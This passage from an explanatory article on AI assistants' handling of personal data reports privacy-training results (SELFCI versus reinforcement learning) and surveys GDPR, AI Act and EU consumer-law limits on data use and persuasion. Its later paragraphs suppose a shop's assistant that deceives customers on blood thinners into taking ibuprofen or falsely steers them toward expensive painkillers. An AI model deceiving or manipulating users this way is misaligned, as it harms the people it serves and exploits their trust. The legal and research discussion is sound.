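| Qwen3 4B, no extra training | 33% | 75% | 26% | 41% |
| With reinforcement learning | 41% | 68% | 27% | 38% |
| With SELFCI | 82% | 69% | 57% | 32% |

The two methods did about equally well with Llama, while SELFCI did far better with Qwen. Across all seven models, SELFCI had the highest share of replies that got both things right, but only 44% to 66% did. Four of the seven models also became less likely to include the facts a task needed, so the extra discretion sometimes made replies less useful.

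SELFCI's advantage was larger when personal facts built up over time, as they do in an assistant's memory. In a test where a model carried out 48 tasks for the same user, it eventually leaked about 26% of the protected facts without extra training and 21% with reinforcement learning, but under 5% with SELFCI. The test used only one model. The training data were synthetic, with every fact marked as suitable or unsuitable, and real conversations don't come with these labels. *It Takes Two* also tested only final replies, so a model might still leak facts through its tool calls or the memories it saves.

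These scores, like those from most privacy tests of language models, don't measure what the assistant asks. Developers could subtract points for unnecessary questions, but they would have to judge each question by all the answers a user might have given. If they considered only the answer the user gave, they would train the model to stop asking about rare emergencies.

### What European law requires

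The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to regulating questions. Its principle of data minimization says that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, which resembles the rule about asking only what could change the advice. But the requirement that data be adequate can also require a company to ask for more. A company that offers to check whether drugs are safe together, for example, needs to know which drugs the person takes. EU investment rules are more explicit and require a firm that gives personal investment advice to ask about the client's finances, knowledge and goals, and to check that its recommendation is suitable.

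How much data is necessary depends on the purpose, which companies write themselves, and almost any fact could help to "personalize your experience". Purpose limitation is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not use them later in an incompatible way. In 2013, European data protection authorities wrote that a purpose such as improving users' experience is usually too vague without more detail. To decide whether a new use is compatible, a company has to consider how closely the new use relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use might affect the person. Someone who mentioned Eliquis to get safe advice would have a strong argument against the company using that information for advertising.

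The GDPR also bans the use of special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer's order for medicines from an online pharmacy counts as health data even if the medicines need no prescription. The same year, in a case against Meta, it ruled that the principle of data minimization forbids a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted adverts without limits on time or type. Debts, loneliness and a fear of failure aren't special categories in themselves, although an assistant could use any of them to make advice more persuasive.

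Two bans in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, deal directly with persuasion. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The second covers systems that materially distort a person's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Under both bans, the distortion of behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and it can be either the aim of the system or just its effect.

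These thresholds could cover a shop's assistant that deceives people on blood thinners into taking ibuprofen, since serious bleeding is surely a significant harm. They probably wouldn't cover one that flatters someone into a slightly worse phone plan. The Act's introductory text says that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. It also says harm from exploiting a vulnerability can build up over time, which could matter for an assistant that gives the same person slightly bad advice for years. But somebody would have to connect hundreds of small decisions to the assistant, and each might look reasonable.

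EU consumer law has a lower threshold. It bans misleading or aggressive sales practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, even if nobody suffers significant harm. If a shop's assistant learns that a customer worries about side effects and falsely calls an expensive painkiller gentler than the cheap one, the customer may have a case. The case is much weaker if the assistant truthfully calls the expensive one gentle but doesn't mention that the cheap one is just as gentle.
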